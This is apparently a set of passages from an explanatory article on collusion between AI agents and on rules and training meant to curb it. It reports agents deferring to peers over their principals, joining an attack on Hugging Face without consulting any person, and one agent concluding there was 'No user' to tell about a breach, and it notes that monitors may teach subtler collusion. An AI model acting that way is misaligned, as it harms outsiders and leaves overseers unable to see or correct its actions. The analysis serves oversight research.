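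Developers decide which behaviour to reward in training, so their disapproval has some influence whichever definition they use. They can still give agents a more specific rule, such as not taking on work outside their task just because another agent asks. Training worked for the rule about complete logs, but that rule is much narrower than a general ban on collusion.

Training agents to help one another can work against such a rule. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to one another in July. Developers may therefore need to include training examples in which agents should turn down a peer's request. Anderson also warns that if collusion still earns a high reward, adding a model to monitor for it may teach agents to collude more subtly.

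An agent deciding whether to help a peer often won't know who might lose or how a court would judge the arrangement. It can more easily ask whether it would willingly tell its principal and any outsider what it is about to do. If A would rather C didn't find out why C's job had moved down the computing queue, A has a reason to check with its principal before helping B. Willingness to tell the principal isn't enough, because an agent ordered to fix prices would readily tell its owner. That agent should also consider whether it would tell the buyers.

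It matters whom an agent consults. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Their caution stopped the email, but neither agent consulted a person, and the attack continued.

A rule that agents must disclose everything would send their principals too many messages, and a fixed list of required disclosures would miss new kinds of arrangement. It may be more practical to require an agent to report any arrangement with another agent that takes it outside its own task. Somebody also has to be there to receive the report. One agent in the July incident found what it recognised as a massive security breach, considered notifying someone, and concluded that there was "No user" to tell.
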